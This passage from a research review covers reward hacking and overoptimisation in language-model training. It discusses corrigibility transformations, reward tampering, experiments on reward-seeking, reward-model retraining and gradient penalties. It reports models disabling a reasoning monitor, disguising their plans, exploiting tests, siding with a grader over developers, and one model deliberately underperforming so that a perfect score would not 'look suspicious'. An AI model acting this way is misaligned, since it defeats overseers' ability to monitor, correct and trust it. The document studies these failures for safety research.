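An agent may also have a reason to deceive a monitor, such as a model that reads the agent's written reasoning and reports suspicious plans. *Defining monitorable and useful goals* (Hudson, 2025) applies the same formula to this case. The agent can override the monitor's reports without penalty, and its reward for an action is the predicted value of that action if it did override them. It also gets a small bonus for leaving the reports alone. Deceiving the monitor then takes effort and gains the agent nothing. The agent has no reason to help the monitor either, so its written reasoning could still be misleading by accident.

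The method is meant to help developers train against behaviour that a monitor catches. If they penalise an agent whenever the monitor catches it, they also reward it for hiding better. Once the agent has learned to conceal the behaviour, developers stop getting examples they could use to correct the reward model. Under the transformation, getting caught doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training doesn't favour concealment and developers keep getting examples. *Defining monitorable and useful goals* makes this argument conceptually, without experiments, and does not yet recommend that developers train on what monitors catch.

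Hudson's paper on corrigibility later included a related test with three language models. The models received 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt told them to do this and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected the plan. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73.4% of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced that rate to 1.0%, and the rate at which the models tried to disguise their reasoning from 17.3% to 0.1%.

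That prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The first drop therefore mostly shows that the models followed an instruction. The second drop is closer to a test of the theory, because the prompt still mentioned that disguised reasoning could help the models avoid detection. But that prompt also left out the other prompts' aim of not getting caught.

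### Harm before anyone intervenes

With the transformed goal, the models exploited the tests in 92.2% of cases, about as often as before. The theorem predicts this, because an agent that pursues its original goal just as well until someone updates it will also overoptimise a flawed reward just as much. For a chat model that writes one response and stops, Q is the response's score. The transformation then adds the same bonus to every response for which the model accepts updates, so the model in the crashing-program example would apologise as often as before.

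The agent also does nothing to help people notice a problem. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least to report it. A transformed agent would not spend a move on this, because its reward already assumes that it ignores the button. If the shortest route disabled the tile, the agent would take it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that an agent should perhaps encourage people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor when its prospects look bad, but the transformation gives an agent no reason to do anything similar. Hudson replies that developers can write such duties into the goal before transforming it.

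### Whether refusing is really free

The method works only if the agent expects a refusal to succeed. Suppose the critic in the robot example predicts that some refused signals will lead to a shutdown anyway. If the predicted share is above about 21%, the predicted value of the direct route falls below 16.4, and disabling the tile becomes the better option again. Such a prediction might be accurate, because people who saw an agent refuse to shut down would probably cut its power. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* acknowledges that agents still have a reason to resist shutdowns that don't come through a channel the developers have designated. Developers would therefore have to make refusals work, at least in the situations from which the critic learns, and then rely on the agent never to refuse.

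Some ways of blocking an update may not lower the agent's reward. The agent would then be indifferent between blocking the update and allowing it, so Hudson advises developers to set up the designated channels so that disrupting them does lower the reward.

The argument also assumes that the agent maximises its immediate reward and judges actions by what they cause. A reader of *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that language models can make decisions in other ways and may not maximise reward at all. Hudson answered that training would probably select against other ways of deciding, and that a model which maximises nothing has less reason to resist updates. In either case, the rewards consistently reinforce accepting updates.

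It is unclear whether that habit would persist in situations unlike those in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's view that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-sustaining, and concludes that no existing result settles the matter. The grid-world results don't answer this either, because Hudson tested the agents on the same kinds of maps they had trained on. The language models had only read a description of the transformed goal, and Hudson leaves training a model on the transformed reward to later experiments.

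## Objections that apply to every intermediary

Four objections apply to all six proposals. An intermediary may lack the information it needs, and the reward it produces is another proxy. The agent may come to pursue the reward process instead of the task. Developers might gain more by improving the reward model or the training algorithm than by adding an intermediary.

### Two responses with the same score

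Suppose a correct program and an exploit that stores the expected outputs both score 3, while a program that fails scores 0. The reference policy writes correct programs 20% of the time, exploits 5% and failing programs 75%. An intermediary that computes the new reward as a function of the score alone must give correct programs and exploits the same reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on its new reward, so correct programs stay exactly four times as common as exploits for any function and any β.

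Training can change only how often the policy scores 3. If that share rises from 25% to 100%, correct programs rise from 20% to 80% and exploits from 5% to 20%. If the true reward is 1 for a correct program, 0 for a failed one and −2 for an exploit, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.40. But if the true reward for an exploit is −5, because someone deploys it, the average falls from −0.05 to −0.20. In that case, a rewriting that uses only the score could raise the average only by making the model fail more often.

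The same reasoning applies when there are many scores. The intermediary can shift the policy from one score to another, but the mix of responses at each score stays as it was in the reference policy. The policy's average true reward therefore can't exceed the average at the best score. In the crashing-program example, the best score is the explanation's score of 1, and a reward that peaked there would produce the right answer. An increasing function can't peak there because it keeps the responses in order. Choosing one that does requires knowing that quality peaks at 1, which can't be learned from the scores alone.

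An intermediary must therefore either add information or weaken optimisation. Weakening optimisation keeps exploits rare but also gives up some of the good responses.

The best reply is that most of the proposals use more than the score, and the extra information need not come from new human judgements. Beigi and colleagues' detector used the reward model's activations to separate genuine responses from exploits, even though the two groups had nearly the same average score. But the extra information helps only if it differs between the good response and the exploit, and a bias that the labellers share can prevent that.

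### The rewritten reward is still a proxy

An intermediary gives the agent another estimate of what people want to train on. By Skalse and colleagues' first theorem, this estimate is hackable unless it ranks every policy as the true reward does. An agent that optimises the estimate hard enough may find its errors, just as it would have found those of the original score. A second intermediary produces a third estimate, so adding more intermediaries never ends the regress.

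However, a hackable proxy does harm only if training reaches its errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, moderate optimisation raised the gold score. An intermediary can be useful if it allows more optimisation before the harm begins.

Tang, Chen and He's upper bound on the gap between the proxy and true rewards, ε√(1 + χ²), gives a rough measure of how much more optimisation a more accurate proxy allows. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is about n/2. If the proxy's error ε is 0.1 and developers will tolerate a gap of 0.5, they can choose from about 50 samples. If an intermediary halves the error to 0.05, they can choose from about 200. Halving the error therefore allows four times as many samples under the same guarantee, but the number is still limited.

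Developers could also keep correcting the reward during training. It would then have to be right only about the policies that training can reach before the next correction, not about every possible policy. Later corrections can deal with the errors that earlier ones leave.

Both replies depend on something outside the intermediary. Developers need some estimate of how wrong the proxy is if they are to limit optimisation sensibly, and they need judges who notice its remaining errors if they are to keep repairing it. If the judges miss an error, developers who rely on later corrections might optimise further than they otherwise would have.

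### Changing the reward instead of doing the task

An agent might also interfere with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The agent can change the reward function, for instance by altering its code or the feedback that trains it. It can also change the function's inputs, as when a self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Both differ from finding an output that an intact reward function overrates.

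The argument that agents will tamper has three premises:

- The reward process is part of the world in which the agent acts.
- The agent chooses its actions for the reward it expects to receive.
- Some action available to the agent would increase that reward by changing the process.

Together, these premises make tampering a way for the agent to achieve its goal. An intermediary removes none of them, and its own code and data give the agent more to tamper with. Penalties built into the reward don't solve this either because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the original reward function can't penalise the agent once another has replaced it.

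Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also switch the values itself by stepping on two tiles. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The table shows the reward per step once the agent has finished moving them.

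| How the agent plans | What it does | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will receive | Sets both values to +1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores the effect of later corrections | Passes the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

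The last two agents judge imagined futures by the reward function they have now, so neither gains by installing a more generous one. But the agent that foresees the effect of a correction protects its faulty function from the user, while the one that ignores this effect has no reason to avoid the user. Hudson's corrigibility transformation similarly values each action as if the agent would reject any update.

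Tampering with the inputs needs a different remedy, such as applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera still believes that the goal area is empty. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. The remedies also assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, which is often not quite true. They don't explain how to specify a good reward, so an agent that never tampers could still give the useless apology.

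### Whether trained models pursue reward

Alex Turner disputed the second premise in 2022. During training, the reward determines which of the model's computations an update strengthens. The model can therefore acquire habits that earn high rewards without representing reward or wanting it. For example, a model rewarded for correct code may become disposed to write correct code. Everitt and colleagues' analysis doesn't rule this out, because their diagrams can prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper but can't prove that it has one.

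Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept Turner's distinction and test which description fits real models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

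The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs in which the two conflicted, by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. They trained one copy to believe that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other to believe the reverse. They didn't state these preferences in a prompt, which would have been simpler, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

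Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
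| Earlier | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

A similar trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so it had not just become more responsive to instructions in the documents generally. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

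These results show that some trained models act on beliefs about reward, so Turner's point may or may not hold for a particular model. They don't show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

One possible explanation is the variety of training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training favours reasoning about reward, even if such reasoning is very rare at first. For example, suppose a habit suited to one task starts out a thousand times as common as reasoning about the grader, and each round of training multiplies whatever works on that round's task by 1.1. After a hundred rounds on a single task, the ratio is unchanged, because both have worked every time. If the hundred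 rounds cover ten tasks equally, each specialised habit grows in only ten rounds, while reasoning about the grader grows in all hundred and ends up about five times as common as any one of the habits.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research, offers a way to examine such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

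How far an intermediary's benefits extend depends partly on whether the model seeks reward. If Turner's account fits a model, lowering the reward for flattery weakens the habit of flattering. If the model seeks reward, the same change may teach it only that this grader rewards flattery less. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could score well on alignment tests and still behave badly where oversight is absent or flawed. They also cite an Anthropic report of a model that obtained a task's correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Improving the rewritten reward would not by itself remove such a motive.

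### Retraining on what the policy now writes

Even if an intermediary helps, the same effort might achieve more elsewhere, such as in retraining the reward model. Retraining could remove some of the model's errors on unfamiliar responses, whereas an intermediary compensates for them.

Fresh human comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They give each comparison the weight

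w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x)],

where y_w and y_l are again the preferred and rejected responses. Comparisons between responses that the current policy often writes then count for more. In the crashing-program example, after training at β = 1, a comparison between the explanation and the apology has a weight of 4.7, against 0.23 for one between the explanation and the hint. A reward model too simple to fit both would now concentrate on the one that involves the apology.

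The researchers alternated between training the policy and retraining the reward model in this way. On summarisation with the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the policy's win rate against reference summaries, measured by a gold reward model, rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the comparisons and judged the results, the rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chat task were only about three points.

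Reweighting may not be the main cause of these gains. Such weights are very noisy, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy after each stage, rather than the original one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, and moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing the KL penalty, which is itself an intermediary.

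*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also gives the reward model's scoring layers a new input, the policy's activations for each response. After each policy update, the method trains those layers on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, treating the first as preferred and the second as rejected. On summarisation, this raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, on labels derived from the original reward model's scores, lowered it to 66.9%.

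This fits the information argument, since recycling the scores did harm and adding the activations helped. But on dialogue tasks, recycling the scores helped slightly. With a Llama model, the length-controlled win rate was 28.4% with a frozen reward model, 31.0% with recycled scores and 34.5% with the activations. Replacing the activations with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%. The activations contain no new human judgements, so neither method would correct a bias that the labellers shared.

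### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and change how the policy learns from it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to a response causes a large change in its score. Sharp peaks are a sign that the proxy is wrong, because nearly identical responses should have similar true rewards. For example, if two such responses differ by 3 points on the proxy but by at most 0.5 in true reward, then under the Bradley-Terry model the proxy scores imply that 95% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response, when at most 62% would.

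The method steers training away from such peaks by maximising

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where φ stands for the policy's weights, J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇J measures how steeply the reward changes as the weights change. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the method takes a small trial step along the gradient, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. In one set-up this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

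The table compares Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The chat figures are win rates against reference responses, and the maths figures are the share of correct answers.

| Task and model size | Before training (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
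| Maths, language model judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Maths, language model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Maths, automatic check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths, automatic check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The largest gains came where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without a penalty, models fooled the language model judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The evidence from chat is weaker because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

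The paper also offers an explanation for why moving the KL penalty's reference policy helps. In theory, i such moves give the same optimal policy as a single penalty of strength β/i. But lowering β did not work as well as moving the reference, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds. When the researchers trained for long enough between moves, the gradient shrank and the policy settled in a flatter region, where the reward model was more accurate.

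The theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly holds for text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a proxy can have a broad, flat region where it is wrong, although they didn't encounter one. A general preference for apologies might create such a region. If every apologetic response scores well, small changes to one hardly affect its score, so the gradient penalty would do little to move the policy away.

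These results are good evidence against relying on the KL penalty alone. They are weaker evidence about the other intermediaries, because neither of Ackermann and colleagues' papers tested them. Developers can also combine methods by retraining the reward model, rewriting its score and penalising sharp gradients in the same run.

### Training without a separate reward

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have no separate score to rewrite, but they still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern with three such methods, on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

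This happens because the training loss depends only on how much more the policy has come to favour the preferred response over the rejected one. Suppose that the comparisons for the crashing program cover only the explanation and the hint. One policy gives the explanation 81.8% of the time, the hint 8.2% and the apology 10%. Another gives the explanation 10% of the time, the hint 1% and the apology 89%. Both policies have the same loss because each gives the explanation ten times as often as the hint, even though the second usually apologises. Training can therefore move probability to responses that nobody has compared.

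Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, observed this decline in a three-billion-parameter model trained to write summaries. Under weak regularisation, most of the existing methods they tested peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse. To counter this, they weight each comparison by the same ratio w that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama use, with an upper limit to control noise. In the example, the comparison has a weight of 0.37 under the first policy and 0.006 under the second. Once the policy has drifted away from the responses in the data, those comparisons hardly affect it, so training slows almost to a stop.

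With this change, performance on summaries kept improving or levelled off. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 chose the new policy's responses over the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO). On AlpacaEval 2.0, the new policy scored 6.3% and ordinary DPO 5.8%, while a rival method with a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy scored 6.9%.
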